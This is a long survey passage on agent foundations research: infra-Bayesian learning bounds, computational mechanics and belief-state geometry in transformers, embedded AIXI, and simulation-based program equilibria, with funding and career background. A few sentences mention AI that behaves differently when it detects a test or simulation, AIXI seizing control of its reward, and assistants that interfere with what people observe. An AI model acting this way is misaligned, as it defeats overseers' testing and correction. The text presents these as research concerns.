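A part is rarely safe whatever happens around it. Take a pump that stays below its pressure limit only if the incoming pressure stays below 5 bar. Its certificate therefore needs an assumption about what comes in and a guarantee about what goes out. If *s* is the pump's state and *i* its input, the certificate has to establish two things:

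- If *s* is safe and *i* meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If *s* is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

Two such pumps can be connected in a loop, so that each feeds the other and each guarantees an outgoing pressure below 5 bar. If both start in safe states, both stay safe. A pump's output depends only on its present state, so both outputs start below 5 bar. Both inputs are therefore below 5 bar too, and both pumps are still safe a moment later, when the same reasoning applies again. Each pump's safety depends on the other's, but the argument isn't circular, because it relies only on the other pump having been safe a moment earlier.

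An engineer who connects certified parts only has to check that the parts' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, satisfy each part's assumption. This saves a lot of work because ten parts with ten states each have ten billion joint states, while their separate certificates cover only a hundred states in total.

Computer scientists have used this method for decades. Capucci and Myers give it a single algebraic form that covers simple automata, systems that behave randomly and systems described by differential equations. In the last case, the certificate is a Lyapunov function, a score that falls as a system settles, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. They leave practical tools to future work. They thank Giacobbe and David Corfield, who lead two other TA1.1 projects, so some teams were evidently using each other's expertise, as ARIA had hoped.

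The method also has some bearing on corrigibility. "Corrigibility" (2015) requires that any machine an agent builds obey the agent's shutdown button, and a certificate could guarantee that a machine stops when the button is pressed. But the guarantee would cover only certified machines, and it would not remove any reason the agent had to build uncertified ones.

### An agent smaller than its world

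Kosoy calls her research programme the learning-theoretic agenda. Learning theorists prove how quickly a learner can come to perform well under given assumptions. She wants such proofs for agents in the real world, where the usual assumptions fail.

A standard Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each giving a probability for everything the agent might observe, and shifts its confidence towards those that predict well. Proofs that the agent will learn to act well usually assume realizability, meaning that one hypothesis is exactly true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that this is often unrealistic for agents in the physical world. An exact description of the world would have an astronomical number of states. The world is also far more computationally complex than the agent, so the agent could not work with a list of hypotheses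 that included the true one. Emmy, the character in *Embedded Agency* who lives inside the world she reasons about, has this problem.

Kosoy's remedy is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, an agent might see a stream of 0s and 1s in which every second digit is 0 and the others come from a calculation too long for it to carry out. The agent has no correct hypothesis about the whole stream, but it can adopt the true hypothesis that every second digit is 0, leave the rest open, and win bets using that hypothesis.

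A credal set represents what such a hypothesis leaves open. Here the set contains every probability distribution in which every second digit is certain to be 0. The agent can no longer calculate one expected reward for each action, since each distribution in the set may give a different figure. Kosoy's agent takes the lowest figure for each action and picks the action for which this is highest:

choose the action *a* that maximises min over P in K of E_P[reward of *a*]

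where K is the credal set.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the economist Daniel Ellsberg's two-urn puzzle. His one-urn version works the same way. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and each bet pays $100 if the ball has the right colour.

| Winning colours | Expected payoff with *b* black balls | Worst case, *b* from 0 to 60 | Worst case, *b* from 20 to 40 |
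|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $100*b*/90 | $0 | $22.22 |
| Red or yellow | $100(90 − *b*)/90 | $33.33 | $55.56 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution explains both choices, because the first makes sense only if the person expects fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if they expect more than 30. The worst-case rule explains both, because in each pair it favours the bet whose odds are known.

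The last column shows that the rule need not be extremely cautious. If the agent has learned that there are between 20 and 40 black balls, it still prefers the known odds, but it now values a bet on black at $22 instead of nothing.

Such an agent can also benefit from randomising, which a Bayesian never needs to do. Neither a bet on black nor a bet on yellow guarantees anything. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its chance of winning is half the share of black balls plus half the share of yellow balls, which is one third whatever the mix of the two colours. The coin therefore raises the guaranteed expected payoff from $0 to $33.33.

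The mathematics is the same as for a game against an opponent who wants the agent to lose. Kosoy stresses that the opponent need not be real, and that an imaginary one only represents caution about uncertainty that nobody can quantify. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defends this caution for cases where the agent's models may be wrong or the environment may react to the agent's behaviour. An average over bad models may then be a poor guide. This is a good argument when mistakes do serious harm, but when they do little, the agent may turn down good opportunities only because it can't rule out a bad result.

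### How quickly such an agent learns

Kosoy's thesis applies credal sets to repeated decisions. In one example, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day. People in one district take a steady average number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights. The algorithm can't learn how people will react to each setting, because their reactions keep changing. But it can learn the average number of trips, and then find the setting that gives the shortest waiting times under the worst split between beach and cinema.

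Learning theorists measure success by regret, the reward an agent loses because it has to learn. In Kosoy's version, an agent that already knew the true hypothesis could guarantee itself an expected reward of G in each round. Over T rounds, the regret is

T × G − (the expected total reward that the agent receives)

in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. The thesis proves that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, provided that the hypotheses depend on a limited number of unknown quantities in a suitably linear way. Kosoy hoped that others would extend the theory to settings in which the agent's actions change its situation. Appel and Kosoy did this a year later.

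They consider an agent that goes through T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A possible actions. They prove that some algorithm keeps the regret to at most about

H × √(S³ × A × T)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result rests on several assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, the agent sees which state it is in, and every episode starts afresh.
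- Each hypothesis gives a credal set for what may follow each action in each state.
- One of the hypotheses is true, in the sense that the world always stays within its credal sets. Within them, the world may behave as unhelpfully as it likes and may react to everything the agent has done.
- The agent knows how its reward depends on what happens. The rewards are scaled so that the credal sets allow at least one way for the world to behave in which the agent can never expect more than 1 per episode.

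Under this bound, the average loss per episode falls tenfold when the number of episodes rises a hundredfold, whereas the best earlier bound for this setting required a thousandfold rise. Learning may still be slow. In a toy world with five states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the formula limits the total loss over T episodes to 10 × √(250T). The agent can lose at most T, so the bound is uninformative for the first 25,000 episodes.

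The bound also partly answers the worry about excessive caution, since the agent is cautious only about things that none of its hypotheses describe. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If an action's reward is 0.8, for example, "the reward is at least 0.5" and "the reward is at least 0.7" are both true. The agent has low regret against every true hypothesis, so in the long run it has to do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

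Appel and Kosoy use an imaginary prediction market to learn which hypotheses hold. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some money, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds stray far from what a true hypothesis allows, that bettor can expect to make money. Its wealth can't exceed the fixed total, so the odds can't stay wrong for long. Another bettor makes money whenever the market overestimates the agent's reward, which keeps the agent from becoming too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy took the idea partly from the 2017 conference version of logical induction, MIRI's method for pricing unproved mathematical statements.

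Appel and Kosoy's result is progress on the part of the embedded agency problem that arises because the agent is smaller than its world. It still depends on the assumption that one hypothesis is true, but that assumption is much weaker when a hypothesis can leave most of the world unspecified. The main gap is that their algorithm is not efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound. This gap is especially important because the argument starts from an agent with limited computing power.

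The fresh start is also a strong assumption. An AI system that could do permanent harm can't learn about that harm by trying a bad action and starting over, as an agent with thousands of episodes can. Because the theory takes the reward as given, it covers how an agent should pursue a goal under uncertainty but not how people could give it the right goal, or whether it would let them correct it.

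### What it takes to predict

Rosas's project uses computational mechanics, which grew out of research on how well chaotic systems can be predicted. A machine that prints 0s and 1s and has two hidden states, A and B, illustrates the theory's central idea. In state A, it prints 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it prints 0, it stays in A, and if it prints 1, it moves to B. In state B, it always prints 1 and returns to A. There is therefore an even number of 1s between any two 0s.

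Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. After a 0, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after a 0 and two 1s, and the probabilities for all later digits match too, so these histories share a causal state. After a 0 and a single 1, the next digit must be 1, so this history belongs to a different state. Once an observer has seen a 0, there are only two causal states, depending on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. One bit of memory is therefore enough to predict as well as possible. A memory of the last ten digits would be worse, because after a long run of 1s it would no longer show where the run began.

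An observer who has not yet seen a 0 has to track a probability for each state. In the long run, the machine spends two thirds of its time in A, so the observer starts with a belief of 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. Suppose the first digit is a 1. The probability that the machine was in A and printed 1 is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and it would now be in B. The probability that it was in B is also 1/3, and it would now be in A. The observer's belief is therefore 1/2 in each state. If the second digit is also a 1, a similar calculation returns the belief to 2/3 in A. The belief alternates between these two until the first 0 appears, after which the observer always knows the state.

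The observer therefore needs four beliefs, with probabilities for A of 2/3, 1/2, 1 and 0, to predict a machine with only two states. In computational mechanics, predicting a process often takes more memory than generating it, because the predictor also has to work out which state the process is in.

Adam Shai, whom PIBBSS supported as an affiliate alongside Rosas, tested whether language models keep track of such beliefs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by processes like the one above. Because they knew each process exactly, they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe after every possible sequence.

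Shai and colleagues' main process had three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues then recorded the network's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. It had 64 numbers for each position in the text. They used linear regression to look for a plane in this 64-dimensional space that matched the ideal observer's beliefs, and they found the fractal there.

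A regression on 64 dimensions might find a pattern by accident, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle and the fractal disappeared.

In a second experiment, the process printed two random bits and then a third bit that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. An ideal observer can have 36 beliefs about this process, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. A network that learned only what it needed for its next guess could treat these as the same. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between beliefs in the network closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where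 1 is perfect). Differences in the next-bit probabilities explained far less, with an R² of 0.31. The network kept information about the more distant future, although its training rewarded it only for predicting the next bit. This information was spread over several layers, and the last layer did not contain all of it.

The evidence that these networks represent beliefs is strong. It is less certain whether they use those beliefs to make their predictions, because a regression shows what information is present but not how the network uses it. The networks were also small, and the processes were much simpler than human language. The networks predicted symbols and didn't choose actions, so the experiment concerns how a system represents its world more than how it acts.

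### The smallest world for testing an agent

Later work extended these ideas to agents. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) starts from the problem of testing an AI system in a simulated world before its release. An accurate simulation can require a great deal of computation, which limits how many tests people can run. But someone testing a simple robot doesn't need to simulate the quantum physics of the whole planet.

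The title refers to a philosophical thought experiment about a brain in a vat. A computer reads the brain's signals and sends back suitable sensations, and the brain can't tell that its surroundings are not real. Rosas and colleagues apply this to AI. An agent knows the world only through its actions and what it observes after them. If two simulations produce observations with the same probabilities for every sequence of actions, no agent can tell them apart, however intelligent it is. The tester can therefore use whichever is more convenient.

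A simulation can always work by storing the agent's entire history and calculating the next observation from it, but this takes more and more memory. The tester can reduce the memory without changing the agent's experience by merging states. Two states can merge if, for every action, they give the same probabilities of what the agent will observe and of which merged group comes next. However, merging doesn't always produce the smallest possible simulation, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general method that does for simulations that use ordinary probabilities.

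Such a method exists if the simulation may assign negative "probabilities" to its hidden states. The test still works because the predictions about what the agent observes are still ordinary probabilities. Allowing negative values makes the test more efficient, but nobody can interpret what is happening inside the simulated world, since a state with a probability of −0.2 has no obvious meaning.

To find out what the agent could have learned, a tester needs a different simulation, one whose state depends only on what has already happened. Rosas and colleagues group histories as before, but with actions included, and put two histories together if they give the same probabilities of future observations for every possible sequence of future actions. They prove that this gives the smallest such simulation, and that every other one can be reduced to it by merging states. An observer's beliefs about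 any hidden world therefore reduce to the same set of states. Kosoy had described the same construction in 2019 as "instrumental states", so the two projects share some mathematics.

The machine with states A and B shows why one simulation can't serve every purpose. A tester needs only the two hidden states to produce the right digits, but needs all four beliefs to study what an observer could know at each moment.

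Rosas and colleagues also consider simulations that run backwards, so that a tester can start from a disaster and trace the events that led to it. This requires the previous state to depend only on the present state and the action between them. Many simulated worlds don't meet this condition, but a tester can still use later events to estimate how the world began.

These results help a tester make a simulation smaller, but not more accurate. If the original leaves out storms, so will the smaller version. The claim is that no agent could tell the smaller simulation from the original. An agent that knows enough about the real world might still recognise a simulation by its errors and behave differently during the test. A tester therefore depends on the accuracy of the world model, as a gatekeeper does.

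The agent in this theory also resembles Alexei, the video-game player from *Embedded Agency*, more than Emmy. It stands outside the simulated world and exchanges actions and observations with it through a fixed channel. That assumption is reasonable for a test, where people control the channel, but the theory doesn't cover an agent that can change the hardware it runs on.

### Posts, money and publication

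ARIA lists Kosoy's project under the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a non-profit. Her group is called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which Alexander Appel gives as his affiliation. Kosoy wrote her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and her address in the 2025 paper is the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa.

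Appel and Kosoy thank MIRI, the Effective Ventures Foundation USA, ARIA and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation for funding. ARIA is the only public body among them, and the others already supported research on AI risk. ARIA's grant therefore added to the group's older sources of funding without replacing them.

Rosas came to AI safety through PIBBSS. In a testimonial in PIBBSS's 2024 funding request, he says he had not known how to start until he attended a PIBBSS retreat that March. He went on to become a PIBBSS affiliate and then received an ARIA grant, an example of a small fellowship programme finding a researcher whom a larger public funder then supports. The two organisations were also closely connected. At the time of the request, Nora Ammann was both president of PIBBSS's board and a technical specialist on Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple, then the programme director, led the selection,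 so her dual role is not evidence of favouritism. But it does make ARIA's money less independent of the existing circle than its status as a public agency suggests.

Both projects address researchers in established academic fields. Appel and Kosoy compare their bound with earlier results in learning theory, so a referee can judge the improvement without any interest in AI risk. Rosas and colleagues also build on published work in reinforcement learning and control theory. The experiment by Shai and colleagues came from PIBBSS and Shai's organisation Simplex, not from TA1.1. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper on it in 2024.

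Kosoy still recruits partly through the alignment community. She offered to mentor mathematicians and computer scientists in the 2026 PIBBSS fellowship, where a typical project would end in a post on the Alignment Forum. Exceptional fellows might then receive a paid research fellowship at CORAL, if the group had the money.

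## University groups working on embedded agents and program games

By giving a question to one doctoral student after another, a professor can sustain research on it for much longer than ARIA's time-limited funding of Kosoy and Rosas allows. Two senior computer scientists, Marcus Hutter and Vincent Conitzer, have supported agent foundations in this way. Hutter, who invented AIXI, has advised several students who study it. One of them, Cole Wyeth, has examined what goes wrong when an AIXI agent is part of its own world. Conitzer directs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies, among other things, how agents should act when they can read each other's programs.

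### How AIXI decides

In each round, AIXI acts in an unknown environment and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It drops every program that contradicts its percepts so far. Among the remaining programs, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. AIXI then works backwards from the last round in its planning horizon to calculate the expected total reward of each available action, averaged over the weighted programs and assuming that it will choose the best action in every later round. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

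Suppose a lever has given a reward of 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds. The program "the lever always gives 1" fits this history. So does "the lever gives 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 0", but this program must contain the number 1,000, so it is about 10 bits longer and its weight is about a thousand times smaller. If these were the only two candidates, AIXI would expect a reward of about 0.999 from the lever in the next round.

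Hutter meant AIXI to be a standard of ideal behaviour that leaves a designer almost nothing to adjust. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he and Wyeth call it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from the physical world. AIXI's calculation assumes it will go on choosing by the same rule, so it can represent a world in which its later actions have no effect, but not one in which someone reprograms the computer it runs on.

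### An agent that predicts its own actions

The obvious repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions the way it predicts everything else. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter knew of no detailed analysis. They call the repaired agent joint AIXI. An ordinary AIXI hypothesis is a program that receives actions and returns percepts, whereas a joint AIXI hypothesis is a program that prints the whole history of actions and percepts, as if one process had generated both.

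Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose it has two equally weighted hypotheses about a pair of buttons. In the first, the agent presses the left button 90% of the time, and every round pays 1. In the second, it presses left 10% of the time, and every round pays 0. If the agent considers pressing left, the first hypothesis becomes nine times as likely as the second, so it expects 0.9 from the left button and 0.1 from the right. It therefore presses left, even though neither hypothesis says the buttons affect the payment. Ordinary AIXI doesn't treat its actions as evidence, so it expects 0.5 from either button.

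Philosophers call this method evidential decision theory. It ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be, whereas causal decision theory ranks them by their effects. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise agent that keeps the joint hypotheses but judges each one only by how well it predicted the percepts, given the actions. In the button example, this agent would again expect 0.5 from either button. It predicts at least as well as both of the other agents, up to a constant factor.

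### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

The proofs assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the agent's actions. AIXI and joint AIXI are harder to compute than any of the worlds they consider, so none of joint AIXI's hypotheses describes the process that chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter made the worst-case assumption because they could find no useful guarantee about such actions.

Wyeth and Hutter's main example is a world that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the percept. A person would notice this within a few rounds. They show that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of it. In infinitely many rounds, its probability for the correct percept falls below a fixed level less than 1. The action sequence has to be uncomputable. The proof adapts a 2011 result by Hutter and two colleagues about predicting selected digits of a sequence.

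Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because one of its hypotheses, that the world copies, has a positive weight and is always right. Its probability for the whole series of percepts can therefore never fall below that weight, whereas joint AIXI's probability for the same series falls to zero. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that there are also histories on which joint AIXI does better by an unlimited factor, but they have not proved it.

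Their positive result helps explain the failure. Some programs print part of a history and then stop, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. It might give 0.60 to the correct percept and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving 0.39 for the history ending there. The usual remedy is to divide by the total, which raises the correct percept's probability to 0.60/0.61, or about 98%. With this correction, joint AIXI's predictions eventually become right in every deterministic environment that produces an endless history, even if an adversary chooses the actions. In the copying world, then, the uncorrected agent learns that the percept won't differ from the action, but it fails because it still gives substantial probability to the history ending.

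Wyeth and Hutter leave two questions open. They doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions, and if it wouldn't, the failure would never occur in practice. Their results are much narrower than the worries in *Embedded Agency*, because they concern prediction and none of the theorems is about an agent that damages or rewrites itself. Still, they replace a common assumption with a precise result, and the failure can be partly repaired.

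*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes another difficulty with joint AIXI, which considers only histories whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Joint AIXI's own choices probably don't have this property, so a history that it helps to create may not be among those it considers.

### Agents that can include themselves

MIRI had already helped develop a better fix, the reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely to print 1 than 0, then print whichever digit makes the answer wrong. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. It avoids this by answering at random, so the program prints each digit half the time.

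In 2015, MIRI researchers used a reflective oracle to construct a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. This agent can have a correct hypothesis about its own choices, so there is no need to imagine that an adversary makes them. A year later, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a reflective oracle that a program can approximate in the limit. A program can therefore also approximate the agent, and its choices improve the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would evaluate a chance to improve itself.

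*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, describes an agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as its environment. The agent, Self-AIXI, predicts what it will do later and chooses the best next action given that prediction, instead of searching through every possible plan. A chess player might similarly judge a move by roughly how they expect to play afterwards. The theory requires the best way of behaving to be among those the agent considers possible for itself, and reflective oracles provide a set of possibilities that includes it.

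Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring came closest to Emmy's situation by modelling an agent as only a collection of bits inside the machine that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter think this model covers every problem of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory. If a theory allows anything to happen to the agent, it is hard to work out from it what the agent should do.

### Hutter's students and a new non-profit

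Doctoral students have been central to this research. Leike (2016) thanks Hutter for spending countless hours on his drafts, and the Australian National University for scholarships that funded several years of his work on AIXI. Catt (2022) wrote the thesis *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* at the same university between July 2018 and April 2022, with Hutter and Joel Veness as supervisors.

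Hutter has since moved to industry. In *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he lists his main post as senior researcher at Google DeepMind in London, where he moved in 2019, and his position in Canberra as honorary professor. He marks the doctoral scholarships and postdoctoral position he announced in 2018 as "postponed". He was able to finish supervising Catt, who then also joined DeepMind, but as an honorary professor in another country he is less well placed to take on new students.

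Wyeth's arrangement partly solves this problem. His paper with Hutter gives his address as the computer science school at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and he says in his forum profile, *Cole Wyeth*, that Professor Ming Li supervises him there while Hutter advises him. Waterloo is thus responsible for his doctorate, and he still has access to the inventor of the theory. But this arrangement requires a willing supervisor elsewhere for each student. In August 2025, Wyeth reported in *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)* that more people were applying for Hutter's advice than Hutter could take on. Hutter's plans included more regular meetings for the whole community and money for a few independent researchers.

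The group publishes in peer-reviewed venues, but not all of its work appears there. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* lists papers by Hutter at several leading machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025, including *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, co-authored with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Cole Wyeth*, a bibliography of Wyeth's papers, lists the one on embeddedness only as a preprint, while another of his 2025 papers appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. Wyeth says he has cared less about academic success since mid-2025. He puts the chance of human-level AI within a few years below 50%, but high enough that he would rather release safety research quickly, so most of it goes online long before publication.

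In July 2026 he took this further by announcing a non-profit, AIXI Labs. According to its job advertisement, which offers £120,000 to £160,000 a year, it is based in London and has a core team of three. Wyeth is executive director, Hutter is research director, and Aram Ebtekar is the founding research scientist. The team wants to design variants of AIXI that behave cautiously and accept correction, then apply the same safeguards to agents based on language models. It is particularly concerned with traps, which are mistakes an agent can't recover from. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning usually assume there are no traps, as Appel and Kosoy's result does by giving every episode a fresh start.

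The founders believe that AI agents will come to resemble some version of AIXI as they become more powerful and pursue longer-term goals, but they concede that this claim needs a more rigorous argument. A commenter on the announcement objected that AIXI solves a different problem from the one AI companies face. AIXI maximises its reward, so it ends up seizing control of the reward. Developers use rewards to shape behaviour, mostly in short training episodes, and will move to longer episodes only if the rewards still work. The objection is a good reason to doubt predictions about real systems that rest on AIXI alone, but it has less force against using AIXI to find out which safeguards fail even in theory.

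Wyeth says he is now focusing more on direct safety research and less on curiosity-driven agent foundations, because he is increasingly convinced that little time may remain. MIRI's leaders gave a similar reason when they ended their support for the subject. The change affects only one student and his new organisation, but they make up a large part of this small group.

### Programs that read each other

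Vincent Conitzer's laboratory, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), works on game theory for advanced AI agents. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer argues that people can design such agents to be fundamentally unlike human players, and that many intuitions about games and decisions then fail. One difference is that an agent may be able to read another agent's program and base its decision on what the other would do. When both agents do this, each is part of the world that the other has to reason about.

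In a program game, each player submits a program, and the programs receive each other's source code and then choose actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. When the game is played once in the ordinary way, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

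One program that changes this cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz used such comparisons to prove a general theorem that any payoffs the players can reach by independent choices are possible in equilibrium, as long as nobody gets less than the others could hold them down to. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. But exact comparison is fragile, because two programs that differ only in the name of a variable will defect against each other.

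In 2014 researchers studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so "if it is provable that we both cooperate, then we do" is provable. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that they both cooperate. The theorem that caused the problem for the agent with the five-dollar bill produces a good result here. However, a program may be unable to prove anything useful about an opponent that is a large neural network.

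Simulating an opponent program is easier than proving things about it. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld, who later did his doctorate with FOCAL, proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's action. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call it the ε-grounded FairBot in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

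Suppose Carla and Dan both submit this program with ε at 5%. Carla's program has a 95% chance of simulating Dan's, which has a 95% chance of simulating Carla's, and so on. The chain would never end if ε were zero, but at 5% it stops after 19 simulations on average and exceeds 100 less than 1% of the time. The innermost program draws the 5% case and cooperates. Each program above it copies the one it simulated, so Carla's actual program cooperates too. The same happens on Dan's side, so both players cooperate with certainty and get 3.

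To see why this is an equilibrium, let Dan submit some other program that cooperates with probability *q* against Carla's. Carla's program simulates it 95% of the time, so she cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*q*. The simulation and the real game use separate random numbers. Dan's average payoff works out as

1.2 + 2.75*q* − 0.95*q*²

which keeps rising as *q* goes from 0 to 1. His best choice is therefore always to cooperate.

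| Dan's program cooperates | Carla's program cooperates | Dan's average payoff | Carla's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.34 | 2.21 |
| Never | 5% | 1.20 | 0.95 |

Carla also loses little if Dan always defects, since she gets 0.95 instead of the 1 she would get by defecting too. But with these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium only if ε is at most one third. If ε were 40%, Dan could raise his average to about 3.02 by defecting one time in six, because Carla's program would too often cooperate without checking.

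Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that the simulating program and the proof-based program also cooperate with each other, and that this too is an equilibrium. The simulating program is sure to cooperate if its opponent does, and the proof-based program relies on this fact in its proof. Two developers can therefore choose different methods without consulting each other and their programs will still cooperate, which is an advantage over programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

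The program also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could safely defect and get 5. Oesterheld discussed this in an interview with Daniel Filan (Filan 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). The equilibrium still holds, but the program isn't the best reply to every opponent.

A more serious doubt is whether real agents fit the model. The model assumes that a program can't tell whether it is being simulated, because it receives the same input either way. If Dan's program could tell, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, and Dan would get 5 and Carla 0. Carla also has to know that the program she simulates is the one Dan will run. These conditions are easiest to meet for published contracts that run automatically on a shared computer system, which Cooper and colleagues give as one application. They would be harder to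 meet for two companies that keep their AI models secret.

### Three or more players

Oesterheld's method fails with more than two players. Suppose each of three programs cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each run then starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the number of runs usually grows without limit. A program would have only a 1 in 19 chance of ever finishing.

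Simulating one opponent chosen at random would avoid this, but Cooper and colleagues give an example in which that isn't enough. Players 2 and 3 each choose between adding 3 to everybody's payoff and taking 8 for themselves. Player 1 can leave the others alone or move 3 from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 both contribute and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 takes the 8, she gets 11, because player 3 still contributes. Punishment by player 1 would reduce this to 8, which is still more than 6, so deterring player 2 also requires player 3 to stop contributing, which leaves player 2 with 5.

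Player 1 therefore needs to know who broke the agreement. If its program simulates only player 2 and finds that she takes the 8, she may have broken it, or she may be punishing player 3 for something he did in a simulation she ran. Player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the count is 3. The program then simulates all the players, itself included, with shortened lists for which the count is 0, 1 and 2. A program with a count of 0 acts immediately, so the simulations always end. The other programs can use every player's actions at each earlier count to identify who defected first.

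A simulated program cannot determine how many counts lie above its own, just as a player in a repeated game may not know which round will be the last. Cooper and colleagues use this similarity to apply results about repeated games to such programs. They prove that these programs can achieve almost all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, namely any possible set of payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. In the example, all three players can get 6.

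Without shared random numbers, the programs still solve the example, because each player's payoff there is a sum of separate contributions from the three players. In other games they fall short, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no method based on simulation alone can achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact comparisons can. Exactly which outcomes are possible is still unknown. Replacing fragile programs with robust ones therefore loses some outcomes, though a public source of random numbers would restore most of them.

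### Posts, papers and money at Carnegie Mellon

These results appeared at AAAI 2025, a major AI conference. ML Anthology's *Oesterheld, Caspar* lists two other papers from that year with Conitzer. One, also at AAAI, is about how to compute the symmetries of a game and find equilibria that respect them. The other, co-written with Russell and published at the machine-learning conference ICML, is about AI assistants that interfere with what a person can observe. That subject is close to corrigibility, because people can't correct an assistant properly if it controls what they see. A 2024 paper is about players who forget what they have already seen or done. Conitzer and Oesterheld had set out the agenda behind this work in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* at AAAI in 2023, so the lab's general programme went through peer review as well as its theorems.

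Agent foundations has mostly lacked senior authors like Conitzer. He made his reputation in other parts of computer science, and Duke University promoted him straight from assistant to full professor in 2011, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. His main appointment at Carnegie Mellon is in computer science, with further links to machine learning, philosophy and the business school. The university also lists him as a professor at Oxford. Unlike most people in this field, he would still be a professor if his lab's grants ran out.

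The lab also trains students. Emanuel Tewolde, first author of the papers on symmetries and forgetting, is a doctoral student of Conitzer's, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Oesterheld was the lab's assistant director during his doctorate. He has since finished it and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. His research there is on improving how AI models reason about questions without checkable answers, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*.

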